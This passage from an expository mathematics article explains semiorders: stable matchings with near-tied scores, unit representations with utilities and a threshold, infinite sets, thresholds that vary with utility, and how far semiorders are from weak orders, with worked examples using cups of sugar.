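| Boris | South, Centre, North | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Clara | Centre, South, North | 70 | 72 | 85 |

At North and South, every gap is larger than the margin, so both have strict rankings. Centre prefers Boris to Clara by 8 points, but Anna is within 4 points of each, so Centre's preferences form the pattern 2+1.

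Suppose Centre breaks its ties by score and ranks Boris first, Anna second and Clara third. Anna and Clara apply to Centre, which keeps Anna and rejects Clara. Clara then applies to South, which keeps her and rejects Boris. Boris applies to Centre, which keeps him and rejects Anna, and Anna goes to North. All three end up with their second choice.

There are two other linear extensions of Centre's preferences, and each gives a different stable matching:

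| Centre's ranking | Anna | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris, Anna, Clara | North (2nd choice) | Centre (2nd choice) | South (2nd choice) |
| Boris, Clara, Anna | North (2nd choice) | South (1st choice) | Centre (1st choice) |
| Anna, Boris, Clara | Centre (1st choice) | North (3rd choice) | South (2nd choice) |

Breaking ties by score gives the matching in the first row, which is worse for Boris and Clara than the one in the second row and no better for Anna. The second matching results when Centre ranks Clara above Anna, although Anna scored 4 points more, a difference that Centre regards as too small to matter.

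### Testing for Pareto optimality

A stable matching is Pareto optimal for the applicants if no other stable matching is better for some of them and worse for none. Kisel'gof tests for this by looking for stable improvement cycles, which Aytek Erdil and Haluk Ergin developed in 2008 for schools that break ties between pupils. In such a cycle, each applicant prefers the next applicant's university to their own, and the last prefers the first applicant's university. No university in the cycle may prefer anyone else who wants to move there over the applicant it would receive in the exchange.

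In the first row of the table, Clara would like Boris's place at Centre, and Boris would like Clara's at South. Anna would also like to move to Centre, but Centre is indifferent between her and Clara. Boris is the only applicant who wants to move to South. He and Clara therefore form a stable improvement cycle, and swapping their places gives the second row.

With a margin of 3 points instead of 5, Centre would prefer Anna to Clara, and the cycle would disappear. Boris and Clara would still gain from swapping, but the resulting matching would be unstable because Anna and Centre would block it. The first matching would be Pareto optimal among the stable ones.

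If there is a cycle, moving the applicants along it gives a better stable matching. Since nobody's assignment becomes worse, nobody wants to move to a university they didn't already want to move to. Those who still want to move cannot block the new matching, because no university prefers them to the applicant it has just received.

Conversely, if a better stable matching exists, there must be a cycle. Every university that admits someone new in the better matching was already full, since otherwise that person would have blocked the old one. It therefore loses at least as many applicants as it gains. Everyone who had a place still has one, so the total number of gains is at least the total number of losses. Gains and losses must therefore be equal at every university, so every applicant who moves leaves a university that also admits someone new.

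When a university admits someone new, it may prefer others who wanted to move there to this newcomer. If so, we pick one of those others to whom it prefers nobody else who wanted to move there. If not, we pick the newcomer. The person we pick must be better off in the new matching, or they would still want the place and would block the matching. They therefore leave a university that also admits someone new, and we can repeat the step there. There are finitely many universities, so we eventually return to one we have already visited, which completes a cycle.

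### Inexact scores and honest applicants

In *Matchings with Interval Order Preferences* (2014), Kisel'gof extends the model to exams that do not measure every applicant equally well. Each applicant has an interval of possible scores, and a university prefers one applicant to another only if the first applicant's entire interval lies above the second's. This is the additive-error rule, with the score as the utility and half the width of the interval as the error.

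A mechanism is strategy-proof for applicants if none of them can ever gain by misreporting their order of choice. Kisel'gof finds that a mechanism that always selects a Pareto-optimal stable matching is not strategy-proof in general. A small change to the example shows why. Suppose that Anna and Boris both rank Centre first, South second and North third, while Clara ranks North first, Centre second and South third. North prefers both Anna and Boris to Clara. Centre prefers Clara to Anna and Boris, between whom it is indifferent.

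If everyone is honest, a Pareto-optimal stable matching sends Clara to North, either Anna or Boris to Centre, and the other to South. Suppose the mechanism gives Centre to Anna. Boris can then claim that North is his second choice and South his third. With this report, no stable matching gives Centre to Anna. If Boris went to South, he and North would block the matching, since North prefers him to Clara. If he went to North, Clara would be left with South, and she and Centre would block it. The only Pareto-optimal stable matching gives Centre to Boris, so he gets his first choice by lying. If the mechanism had given Centre to Boris, Anna could have done the same.

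Kisel'gof instead proposes deferred acceptance with a special rule for breaking ties. This mechanism is strategy-proof for applicants. It can still produce a matching that is not Pareto optimal, but it is less likely to do so than deferred acceptance with random tie-breaking.

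## Representing a semiorder by utilities and a threshold

Scott and Suppes proved in 1958 that every semiorder on a finite set has a unit representation, which is a utility function u such that x P y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + 1.

The threshold can be set to 1 because utility has no natural unit. If prices represent a buyer's preferences with a threshold of $2,000, dividing every price by 2,000 gives a representation with a threshold of 1.

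*Unit representation of semiorders I* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2021) lists twelve later proofs of the theorem, from 1963 to 2009. The proof below turns the preferences into inequalities and shows that these inequalities have a solution. Aleskerov and colleagues call this approach the potential technique.

### Preferences as inequalities

Each pair of options constrains the difference between their utilities. If x P y, then u(x) must be greater than u(y) + 1. If x I y, then u(x) and u(y) can differ by at most 1.

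These limits can conflict around a cycle, which is a list of options that ends where it began. At each step, the person either prefers the current option to the next (a P step) or is indifferent between them (an I step). Utility falls by more than 1 at each P step and rises by at most 1 at each I step. It must end at its starting value, but it cannot if the cycle has at least one P step and at least as many P steps as I steps. We call such a cycle bad.

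Both forbidden patterns contain a bad cycle, with two P steps and two I steps:

| Pattern | Bad cycle | What the inequalities require |
|---|---|---|
| 2+2 | x P y, y I z, z P w, w I x | u(x) > u(y) + 1 ≥ u(z) > u(w) + 1 ≥ u(x) |
| 3+1 | x P y, y P z, z I w, w I x | u(x) > u(y) + 1 > u(z) + 2 ≥ u(w) + 1 ≥ u(x) |

In both cases u(x) would have to be greater than itself.

### Why semiorders have no bad cycles

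Suppose that a semiorder had a bad cycle. We can shorten it repeatedly until it contradicts one of the axioms.

If the cycle contains two P steps followed by an I step, say x P y, y P z and z I w, then semitransitivity implies x P w or w P z. Since z I w excludes w P z, x P w must hold. One P step from x to w can therefore replace all three steps.

If the cycle has an I step but never two P steps followed by an I step, then no two P steps are adjacent, so an I step follows every P step. A bad cycle cannot have more I steps than P steps, so the two kinds alternate. If there are more than two steps, the cycle contains x P y, y I z and z P w. Luce's third axiom, which follows from the Ferrers condition, gives x P w, so one P step can again replace these three steps.

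Each replacement removes one P step and one I step, so the cycle remains bad. Eventually we reach either a cycle of P steps alone, which is impossible because P is transitive and irreflexive, or a cycle with x P y and y I x, which contradicts the definition of indifference. Therefore a semiorder has no bad cycles.

### From inequalities to utilities

We still have to show that the inequalities have a solution when there are no bad cycles. This follows from the general result that a set of limits on differences between numbers has a solution exactly when the limits around every cycle are compatible. *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders with Interval Lengths* (2017) also uses this result. The proof of the general result also gives us a way to calculate the utilities.

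Let n be the number of options. A route is a sequence of P steps and I steps from one option to another. Each P step scores 1 + 1/n and each I step scores −1. An option's utility is the highest total score of any route that starts there, including the route with no steps, which scores 0.

A highest score always exists, because going round a cycle lowers the score. If a cycle without repeated options has p steps of type P, it has at least p + 1 of type I, so its score is at most p/n − 1, which is negative because p is less than n. The best route therefore never needs to visit an option twice, which leaves only finitely many routes to compare.

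These utilities satisfy all the inequalities. If x P y, one route from x goes to y and then follows the best route from there, so u(x) is at least u(y) + 1 + 1/n. If x I y, then by the same argument u(x) is at least u(y) − 1 and u(y) is at least u(x) − 1.

With five cups, a P step scores 1.2:

| Cup | A best route | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | no steps | 0 |
| c2 | c2 I c3, c3 P c1 | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 |
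| c3 | c3 P c1 | 1.2 |
| c4 | c4 P c2, c2 I c3, c3 P c1 | 1.2 − 1 + 1.2 = 1.4 |
| c5 | c5 P c3, c3 P c1 | 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 |

The utilities of neighbouring cups differ by at most 1 and those of all other pairs by at least 1.2, so these utilities reproduce the person's preferences. They differ from the utilities we started with, which were 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.5.

### Intervals of equal length

We can also draw each option x as an interval from u(x) to u(x) + 1. The person prefers x to y exactly when the interval for x lies entirely above the interval for y, and is indifferent when the two overlap or touch. With the original utilities, the interval for c1 runs from 0 to 1, c2 from 0.6 to 1.6 and c3 from 1.2 to 2.2. The interval for c2 overlaps the other two, while the interval for c3 lies entirely above that for c1. Balof, Doignon and Fiorini note in *The Representation Polyhedron of a Semiorder*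 that semiorders are also known as unit interval orders for this reason.

In an interval order, the intervals can have different lengths. The unlabelled cup w runs from 0.8 to 2.8, so it overlaps both c1 and c5 and contains c3. An interval of length 1 could not overlap both c1 and c5, because c3 lies between them, has length 1 and has a gap on each side.

Fishburn extended this reasoning to intervals whose lengths vary within limits, and *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders with Interval Lengths* gives a shorter proof of his theorem. For any whole number k, an interval order has a representation with all lengths between 1 and k exactly when it does not contain a chain of k + 2 options that are all indifferent to one further option. An interval that overlaps both ends of such a chain must cover the k intervals in the middle and the gaps between them, so it is longer than k. When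 k = 1, the condition excludes 3+1, which leaves the semiorders. The six cups contain 3+1 but no chain of four, so they can be represented with lengths between 1 and 2.

### What the utilities tell us

For a weak order, only the ranking of the utilities has meaning. A unit representation of a semiorder contains more information, because some gaps between utilities must be larger than 1 and others must not be. We can still add the same number to every utility without changing the preferences, but multiplying them all by 10 would turn many indifferences into preferences.

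Every unit representation u agrees with the trace, which ranks options by their wins and losses. If x beats some z that y does not beat, then u(x) > u(z) + 1 ≥ u(y). If y loses to some z that x does not lose to, then u(y) < u(z) − 1 ≤ u(x).

The sizes of the gaps are less certain. Here are three unit representations of the same preferences over the five cups:

| Utilities | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 |
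|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| from the best routes | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| equally spaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the first and third rows, the gap between c2 and c3 equals the gap between c1 and c2, but in the second row it is five times as large. We therefore can't infer from the preferences whether c3 improves on c2 by more than c2 improves on c1.

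They do limit the distance from c1 to c5. Since c5 P c3 and c3 P c1, the distance must be more than 2. Four indifferences connect c1 to c5, so it can be at most 4.

A longer row of options gives closer limits relative to its length. In Luce's row of 401 cups, suppose the person never notices a difference of 59 cups or fewer but always notices one of 60. Six P steps take us from cup 0 to cup 360, so the utilities at the two ends of the row differ by more than 6. Six I steps of 59 cups and one of 46 cover the whole row, so the utilities at the ends differ by at most 7. We therefore know the total distance to within one threshold from the person's preferences alone.

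### Pirlot's minimal representation

Marc Pirlot showed in 1990 that one representation is the smallest in a precise sense. To define it, let the threshold be any number r, and require all utilities to be at least 0. Also fix a margin, such as 1, so that x P y requires u(x) ≥ u(y) + r + 1, while x I y still requires the utilities to differ by at most r. Without a fixed margin, we could keep halving all the numbers, so there would be no smallest representation.

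Pirlot proved that one solution has both the lowest possible threshold and the lowest possible utility for every option, so minimizing one option's utility does not require raising another's.

For the five cups we can find the minimum directly:

1. c3 must be at least r + 1 above c1 because c3 P c1. It can be at most 2r above c1 because c3 I c2 and c2 I c1. So 2r ≥ r + 1, which means that r is at least 1.
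2. c1 is at least 0, so c3 is at least r + 1, and therefore at least 2.
3. c2 can be at most r below c3, so it is at least 1.
4. c4 is at least r + 1 above c2, so it is at least 3.
5. c5 is at least r + 1 above c3, so it is at least 4.

The equally spaced row in the table above, with utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a threshold of 1, reaches all of these lower limits at once. The original utilities have a threshold of 1, and the smallest gap that counts as a preference is 1.2, so their margin is 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 to make the margin 1 gives utilities of 0, 3, 6, 9.5 and 12.5 and a threshold of 5, none of which is below its lower limit.

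The minimal representation is a convenient standard choice because anyone who starts with the same preferences will get the same numbers. The original utilities had unequal gaps, so the equal spacing in the minimal representation is not evidence that the person finds the cups equally far apart.

Balof and colleagues study all the possible representations together. With the margin fixed, the n utilities and the threshold give a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. The points that satisfy the inequalities form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and Pirlot's representation is one of its corners. At every corner, the threshold and all the utilities are whole-number multiples of the margin.

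Most of the inequalities are redundant. The rest come from two kinds of pairs, called noses and hollows. A nose is a pair with a P b in which a is the lowest-ranked option that the person prefers to b, and b is the highest-ranked option that they like less than a. A hollow is a pair with a I b, and a ranked at least as high as b, in which a is the highest-ranked option indifferent to b, and b is the lowest-ranked option indifferent to a.

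For the five cups, the noses are c3 P c1, c4 P c2 and c5 P c3, and the hollows are the four pairs of neighbouring cups. The seven inequalities from these pairs imply all the others. For example, c5 P c1 adds nothing, because c5 P c3 and c3 P c1 together already require a larger gap than it does. Changing any one nose to an indifference, or any one hollow to a preference for the higher cup, would still give a semiorder.

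### Infinite sets

The theorem does not extend to all infinite sets. Suppose a person's options are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, plus one further option, ω. The person prefers each number to all smaller ones, and prefers ω to every number. This ranking is a weak order, and it has an ordinary utility function that gives each number n a utility of 1 − 1/n and ω a utility of 1.

It has no unit representation. Compared with the utility of 1, the utility of 2 would have to be more than 1 higher, the utility of 3 more than 2 higher, and so on. The utility of ω would have to exceed all of these, and no real number is large enough.

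A threshold of 0 would still represent these preferences. Aleskerov and colleagues give an example from Fishburn in which no threshold works. The person now prefers one number to another only if it is larger by more than 1, so they are indifferent between neighbours such as 5 and 6. They still prefer ω to every number. The threshold must be positive because indifference is not transitive. But the person prefers 3 to 1, 5 to 3 and so on, so ω would again need an infinite utility.

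Intervals of unequal length can represent Fishburn's example. The interval for n runs from n/(n + 1) to (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the interval for ω runs from 1 to 2. The intervals of neighbouring numbers touch, those of numbers further apart have a gap between them, and the interval for ω lies above them all. The intervals get shorter as n grows, but none lies inside another. Aleskerov and colleagues prove that every semiorder on a countable set (one whose members we can list one after another) has a representation in which no interval lies strictly inside another. They consider this a better generalisation to infinite sets than a constant threshold.

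### When a countable set has a unit representation

The two examples fail for the same reason. The utilities of an infinite sequence of better and better options must grow without bound, so no utility is high enough for an option above the whole sequence. An infinite sequence of worse and worse options with an option below it causes the same problem. In a unit representation, every chain of preferences between two fixed options must therefore be finite.

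On a countable set, this condition is also sufficient. Kenneth Manders proved a result of this kind in 1981 using a theorem from mathematical logic, and Avraham Beja and Itzhak Gilboa gave a more elementary proof in 1992. Bouyssou and Pirlot gave a third proof in 2021, which also shows how to build the utilities.

The proof first divides the options into components, placing two options in the same component if a series of indifferences connects them. If m indifferences connect two members of a component, a chain of m or more preferences between them would complete a bad cycle, so no component can contain an infinite chain between two of its members. Every component of a countable semiorder therefore has its own unit representation.

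To build one, Bouyssou and Pirlot divide the component into classes of mutually indifferent options and choose one class as a baseline. They then insert a stand-in for every other option, which they call a ghost, at a suitable place in the baseline. We can illustrate this with the five cups:

1. Divide the cups into the classes {c1, c2}, {c3, c4} and {c5}, with the first as the baseline.
2. Since c3 beats c1 but not c2, put the ghost of c3 between them. Since c4 also beats c2, put its ghost above c2.
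3. Since c5 beats c3 but not c4, put its ghost between theirs.
4. Give c1, c2 and the ghosts of c3, c4 and c5 the numbers 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3.
5. Add 1 for the second class and 2 for the third.

The resulting utilities are 0, 0.3, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.3, another unit representation of the same preferences.

The last task is to join the components. The person prefers every option in a higher component to every option in a lower one. For two components, Estevan (2020), in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, raises all the utilities in the upper component until they start 2 above where the lower component's utilities end. In Fishburn's example, the numbers form one component and ω forms another. Each has a unit representation, but the utilities of the numbers have no upper limit, so no utility is high enough for ω.

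### Larger infinite sets

Some sets, such as all possible amounts of sugar between one cube and five, are uncountable, meaning that their members cannot be listed one after another. In 2010, Juan Carlos Candeal and Esteban Induráin found the conditions for representing a semiorder on such a set by utilities and a threshold. Besides the condition on chains, there must be a countable set E of options that separates every preference. This means that whenever a P b, E contains an option c such that a P c and c ranks at least as high as b, and an option d such that d P b and d ranks no higher than a.

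*Unit representation of semiorders II* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2021) replaces this requirement with two simpler ones. The trace must have an ordinary utility function, and the semiorder must have only countably many noses.

The number of noses matters because each nose leaves a gap on the utility scale. If a P b is a nose, then u(a) − 1 is greater than u(b), and no option can have a utility strictly between these two numbers, because a would beat it and it would rank above b. The gaps do not overlap, and each contains a fraction. Since the fractions are countable, the gaps are too.

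Because of this condition, it matters whether a preference requires a difference of more than 1 or of at least 1. Bouyssou and Pirlot interpret the threshold as the largest unnoticeable difference under the first rule and the smallest noticeable difference under the second. On finite and countable sets, any semiorder that has one kind of representation also has the other. For the original five cups, the largest difference without a preference is 0.7 and the smallest difference with one is 1.2, so a threshold of 1 works under both rules.

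On an uncountable set, a semiorder can have utilities that work under one rule but none that work under the other. Suppose that the options are all the real numbers, and that x P y holds when x is at least y + 1. Each number can then be its own utility under the second rule. But y + 1 and y form a nose for every real number y, so there are uncountably many noses, and no utilities work under the first rule. If x P y instead requires x to be more than y + 1, the same pairs are hollows, and a similar argument shows that no utilities work under the second rule.

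No experiment could detect this difference, since people can compare only finitely many options, but it does affect economic models in which quantities vary continuously. Such models often also need a continuous utility function, so that utility never jumps when an option changes slightly. For weak orders, Gerard Debreu showed in 1964 how to rescale a utility function to remove unwanted jumps. For semiorders, the rescaling must also keep each difference in utility on the same side of the threshold. Estevan determines when this is possible for semiorders without infinite rising or falling chains of preference.

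### Partial representations

Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, propose using several utility functions, each of which may leave out some of the options. The person prefers x to y if at least one function gives x a value more than 1 above y's and no function gives y a value more than 1 above x's. A function that leaves out x or y does not affect the comparison.

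Two functions are enough for the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... with ω above it. The first gives each number n a utility of 2n and leaves out ω. The second gives every number a utility of 0 and gives ω a utility of 2. We read preferences between numbers from the first function, and the preference for ω over every number from the second.

A stricter rule requires every function that includes both options to show the preference between them. The second function breaks this rule because it gives 1 and 2 the same utility, although the person prefers 2. Bosi and colleagues prove that semiorders with infinite chains of this kind need infinitely many functions under the stricter rule. With only finitely many, at least one would have to include ω and infinitely many numbers, and ω would again need an infinite utility. In this example, we could keep the first function and add one for each number that includes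 only that number and ω.

These methods represent more semiorders than a constant threshold can, but they don't let us compare all the options on a single scale.

### Thresholds that vary

On a finite set, the kinds of preference that a threshold can represent depend on how freely it varies:

| Threshold | Preferences it can represent |
|---|---|
| 0 for every pair | weak orders |
| a positive constant | semiorders |
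| non-negative, set by the less preferred option | interval orders |
| non-negative, set separately for each pair | any strict preference without cycles |

The last row includes preferences that are not transitive. Suppose a person prefers x to y and y to z, but is indifferent between x and z. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent this if the threshold is 2 for x and z and 0 for the other two pairs. Aleskerov and colleagues represent any acyclic preference on a countable set in the same way, by setting each pair's threshold below the utility gap when there is a preference and at or above it when there is not. So a model with a separate threshold for every pair excludes only cycles. The additive-error model is much more restrictive, because each option contributes the same error to all its comparisons.

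Another possibility is for the threshold to depend on the utilities themselves. Aleskerov describes a rule on which x P y holds exactly when

u(x) − u(y) > k · u(x)^a · u(y)^a,

where all utilities are positive, k is a positive constant and a is a fixed exponent. If a is positive, the threshold rises with utility, so good options are harder to tell apart than poor ones. If a is negative, the opposite is true. When a = 0, the threshold is the constant k.

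When a = 1, we can divide both sides by u(x) · u(y) to get

1/u(y) − 1/u(x) > k.

So −1/u is a utility function with a constant threshold of k, and the preferences form a semiorder.

When a = 1/2, only the ratio of the utilities matters. With k = 1.5, for example, the person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is more than four times u(y). Taking logarithms turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so these preferences also form a semiorder. In *Biased Quantitative Measurement of Interval Ordered Homothetic Preferences*, Le Menestrel and Lemaire (2004) find a similar result for homothetic preferences, which do not change if we multiply the quantities in both options by the same number. The threshold is represented by a factor that multiplies utility, and this factor is constant exactly when the preferences form a semiorder.

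For any other exponent between 0 and 1, dividing by the two powers gives

u(x)^(1−a) / u(y)^a − u(y)^(1−a) / u(x)^a > k.

The left side rises when u(x) rises and falls when u(y) rises. A preference therefore still holds if we replace x with an option of higher utility or y with one of lower utility. The earlier proofs of the Ferrers condition and semitransitivity use only this property, so the preferences again form a semiorder. Özbay studied this range of exponents in *Numerical representation of binary relations with a multiplicative error function* (2003).

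Aleskerov also lists a = −1, which he and Yusufcan Masatlıoğlu had studied in 2003, as an exponent that always gives a semiorder. This is not correct for the rule as stated. Let k = 1 and take four options with utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0.01. The threshold for each pair is 1 divided by the product of their utilities:

| Utilities compared | Difference | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 0.17 | preference |
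| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | preference |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.33 | preference |
| 3 and 0.01 | 2.99 | 33.3 | indifference |
| 2 and 0.01 | 1.99 | 50 | indifference |
| 1 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | indifference |

The first three options form a chain, and the person is indifferent between the fourth and each of them. This pattern is 3+1, which no semiorder contains.

Every negative exponent allows such an example, because the threshold grows without limit as one of the utilities approaches 0. Exponents above 1 also allow one. Replacing each utility with its reciprocal reverses the ranking and changes the exponent from a to 1 − a, which is negative, and a reversed 3+1 is still a 3+1. So the rule guarantees a semiorder only for exponents from 0 to 1. This fits *A Representation for Intransitive Indifference Relations* (Filiz Ozbay and Ozbay, 2005), which shows that an error of this form always produces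 an interval order or a semiorder, depending on the size of the exponent.

Aleskerov also claims the converse, that these rules can represent any semiorder. On a finite set, this is true even for a = −1. For example, if we add 100 to the original utilities of the five cups and set k = 10,000, the thresholds range from about 0.96 to 0.99. The indifferent gaps are at most 0.7 and the preferred gaps at least 1.2, so the preferences are unchanged. The same method works for any finite semiorder and any exponent, since adding a large enough number to every utility makes the threshold almost constant.

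An observer who sees only a finite set of preferences therefore cannot tell whether the threshold is constant or changes with utility. To find out, they would need to measure the utilities in some other way, or assume that a known quantity such as price represents them.

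## How far semiorders are from rational preference

In a semiorder, indifference may fail to be transitive, but strict preference is transitive and never forms a cycle. Whether this makes semiorders the non-transitive preferences closest to rational ones depends on how we measure closeness. We can compare the axioms that different relations satisfy, or count how many comparisons a person would have to change to get a weak order.

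### What each class gives up

In this table, each class contains all the classes above it. The last two columns show how many relations are in each class when the options have names, so a P b and b P a count as different relations.

| Class | What it gives up | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak orders | nothing | 13 | 75 |
| semiorders | transitive indifference | 19 | 183 |
| interval orders | semitransitivity | 19 | 207 |
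| strict partial orders | the Ferrers condition | 19 | 219 |
| acyclic relations | transitive strict preference | 25 | 543 |
| all asymmetric relations | freedom from cycles | 27 | 729 |

In an interval order, the threshold can vary from one option to another. Strict partial orders are more general and need not fit on a single scale, even with a separate threshold for each option. Strict preference is a strict partial order exactly when "at least as good as" (R) is quasi-transitive.

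Acyclic relations still allow a person to choose. Nishimura and Ok (2022) note in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations* that every finite set has an unbeaten option exactly when strict preference has no cycles. Someone with cyclic preferences may find that every option loses to another, and is also open to a money pump.

*A rational measure of irrationality* (Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson, 2023) ranks preferences in the same order, on the principle that more transitive preferences are more desirable. Semiorders come directly after weak orders in this list, which supports the claim that they are the closest to rational preference, but the list leaves out some narrower classes.

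### Checking the counts

Four options form six pairs, and each pair has three possible outcomes, so there are 3^6 = 729 asymmetric relations. To count the weak orders, we can group the options into levels:

- There is 1 weak order with a single level.
- With two levels, the top one can hold one, two or three options, which gives 4 + 6 + 4 = 14.
- With three levels, one of them holds two options. There are 3 choices for that level and 12 ways to fill the levels, which gives 36.
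- With four levels, there are 24 possible orders.

The total is 75. The semiorders that are not weak orders have one of six shapes:

| Shape | Number |
|---|---|
| a P b is the only preference | 12 |
| a is better than b and c, and d is indifferent to all three | 12 |
| a and b are better than c, and d is indifferent to all three | 12 |
| the pattern of the cups c1 to c4 | 24 |
| 2+1, with a fourth option better than all three | 24 |
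| 2+1, with a fourth option worse than all three | 24 |

These add 108 relations, making 183 semiorders. There are 24 ways to name the options in 3+1, which brings the total to 207, and 12 ways to name them in 2+2, which brings it to 219.

*On the Number of Fixed-Length Semiorders* (Hu, 2014) matches the shapes of semiorders on n options one-to-one with ordered trees on n + 1 nodes, which are branching diagrams where the left-to-right order of the branches matters. This provides another check, since there are 14 such trees with five nodes, which equals the eight shapes of weak orders on four options plus the six in the table.

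Most semiorders on four options are therefore not weak orders, and the proportion that are not grows with the number of options. Of the 2,371 semiorders on five options, only 541 are weak orders.

### Classes between weak orders and semiorders

In 2014 Alfio Giarlotta and Stephen Watson introduced a family of conditions that generalise the Ferrers condition and semitransitivity. Carpentiere and colleagues give a simplified version. For whole numbers m ≥ n ≥ 1, a relation is (m,n)-Ferrers if, whenever

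x1 R x2 R ... R xm and y1 R y2 R ... R yn,

it is also true that x1 R yn or y1 R xm. The same option can appear more than once, and a chain of length 1 is a single option. Satisfying the condition for one pair of numbers implies satisfying it for any smaller pair.

Several of these conditions are familiar:

| Condition | Equivalent requirement |
|---|---|
| (2,1) | P is transitive |
| (2,2) | the Ferrers condition |
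| (3,1) | semitransitivity |
| (3,3) | P is a weak order |

If x R y and y R z, then applying the (3,3) condition with this chain used twice gives x R z, so R is transitive.

Every semiorder satisfies (2,2) and (3,1), and therefore every condition in which m + n is at most 4.

Some semiorders satisfy more conditions than this. A condition fails when yn P x1 and xm P y1, so that the two chains and these two preferences form a cycle. In the pattern of the five cups, each step along a chain climbs at most one place, while each preference falls at least two, so a cycle needs at least four chain steps in total. When m + n = 5, the chains have only three steps, so the five cups satisfy every condition with m + n = 5. They do not satisfy (5,1), because the chain c1 R c2 R c3 R c4 R c5 and the single option c3 would require c1 R c3 or c3 R c5, and both are false.

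Now suppose the five cups are closer together, with utilities of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, so that one cup is preferred to another only if they are at least three places apart. The preference is still a semiorder, but it does not satisfy (3,2), because c1 R c3 R c5 and c2 R c4, but neither c1 R c4 nor c2 R c5.

The pattern 2+1 satisfies every condition in which n is 1 or 2, whatever the value of m. Let a P b be its only preference. A condition can then fail only if the second chain starts at y1 = b and ends at yn = a. When n = 1, this is impossible because y1 and yn are the same option. When n = 2, it would require b R a, which is false. When n = 3, the chain can go from b to a through the third option.

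Some classes of semiorders include more than the weak orders but exclude many other semiorders. Carpentiere and colleagues report that the conditions divide acyclic relations into 14 sets, which they arrange in nine levels of desirability, with weak orders at the top. Some smaller classes are therefore closer to weak orders, in terms of axioms, than semiorders as a whole are.

### How many comparisons need to change

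The distance from a relation to the weak orders is the smallest number of pairs whose comparison we must change to turn the relation into a weak order. Replacing an indifference with a preference counts as one change, and so does removing or reversing a preference.

The pattern 2+1, in which x P y and z is indifferent to both, is one change away from a rational preference. The person could prefer z to y, prefer x to z, or become indifferent between x and y.

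On four options, this measure agrees with the axioms. All 108 semiorders that are not weak orders are one change away from a weak order, while 2+2 and 3+1 are two changes away. In 2+2, where x P y and z P w, adding preferences for x over w and z over y puts x and z on one level above y and w. In 3+1, ranking the separate option below the top of the chain and above the bottom puts it level with the middle option. No single change produces a weak order in either case.

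Any strict partial order one change away from a weak order is a semiorder, however many options there are. If it were not a semiorder, it would contain 2+2 or 3+1, and one change cannot turn either of these into a weak order.

This argument applies only when strict preference is transitive. Suppose that x P y and y P z, but x I z. This relation is not even a strict partial order, yet it is also one change away from a weak order, because we can replace x I z with x P z. The cycle x P y, y P z, z P x is one change away too, since we can reverse the last preference. The Kemeny–Snell–Bogart metric, a standard distance between rankings, counts a reversal as two changes, so the cycle is further away under this metric. But x P y, y P z, x I z is still as close to a weak order as 2+1 is.

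### A long row of cups

Suppose there are n cups in the same pattern as the original five, so the person is indifferent between neighbours and prefers the higher cup in every other pair. The distance to the nearest weak order is then (n − 1)/2, rounded down.

For a row of n cups, at least (n − 1)/2 changes, rounded down, are necessary. The triples (c1, c2, c3), (c3, c4, c5), (c5, c6, c7) and so on each form the pattern 2+1, so we have to change at least one pair in each triple. Neighbouring triples share a cup but not a pair, so no single change can repair two of them. The row contains that many such triples.

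This many changes are also enough. We can put c1 and c2 on the bottom level, c3 and c4 on the next, and so on, with a single cup on the top level if n is odd. Then we only need to change the indifferences between neighbouring cups on different levels, such as c2 and c3.

With five cups, therefore, 2 of the 10 comparisons have to change, and with 101 cups, 50 of the 5,050 do. As cups are added to the row, the share that has to change falls towards zero, so these semiorders are close to weak orders in the second sense as well.

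### Crowded options

The result is very different when many options are within a threshold of one another. Suppose there are three groups of k cups, with a utility of 0 for each cup in the bottom group, 0.6 in the middle group, and 1.2 in the top group. With a threshold of 1, the person prefers every top cup to every bottom cup and is indifferent between the cups in every other pair.

We number the cups in each group from 0 to k − 1. For each bottom cup i and middle cup j, we form a triple with the top cup i + j, subtracting k if the sum is k or more. Any two cups in a triple determine the third, so no two triples share a pair. There are k² triples, each with the pattern 2+1, so reaching a weak order takes at least k² changes. Preferring every middle cup to every bottom cup takes exactly k² changes and produces a weak order.

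With n = 3k cups, the distance is n²/9. This is 9 changes among 36 pairs for 9 cups, and 100 changes among 435 pairs for 30 cups. The ratio of changes to pairs approaches 2/9 as n grows.

Which of two semiorders is closer to a weak order can therefore depend on which sense of closeness is used. The crowded cups are copies of the three options in 2+1, so they satisfy the same (m,n)-Ferrers conditions as 2+1, including (5,1), which the row of five cups fails. They are closer to a weak order than the row is in terms of axioms, but far more of their comparisons have to change to produce one.

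Some relations that are not semiorders are also closer to a weak order than the crowded cups are. One example has nine options, the four in 3+1 and five more that are strictly ranked among themselves and all rank strictly below those four. It is only two changes from a weak order.

We can turn any semiorder into a weak order by changing at most half of the pairs. Removing every preference produces a weak order, and so does breaking every indifference in a way that respects the existing preferences. We choose whichever method changes fewer pairs.

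### What this implies for the simplest semiorders

The simplest semiorders, which Aleskerov singled out, satisfy all the semiorder axioms, so in terms of axioms they are at least as close to weak orders as semiorders in general. But their comparisons can still be far from those of a weak order if they include 2+1 and their definition has the same form as the Ferrers condition.

Conditions of this form apply to all options x, y, z and w, and mention only which of them the person prefers to which. A relation that satisfies such a condition still satisfies it after we add exact copies of its options, because the person's preferences are the same for each copy as for the original. Making k copies of each option in 2+1 produces the crowded cups. So any class defined in this way, however narrow, also includes relations at a distance of n²/9 if it includes 2+1.

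### Measuring the effect on choice

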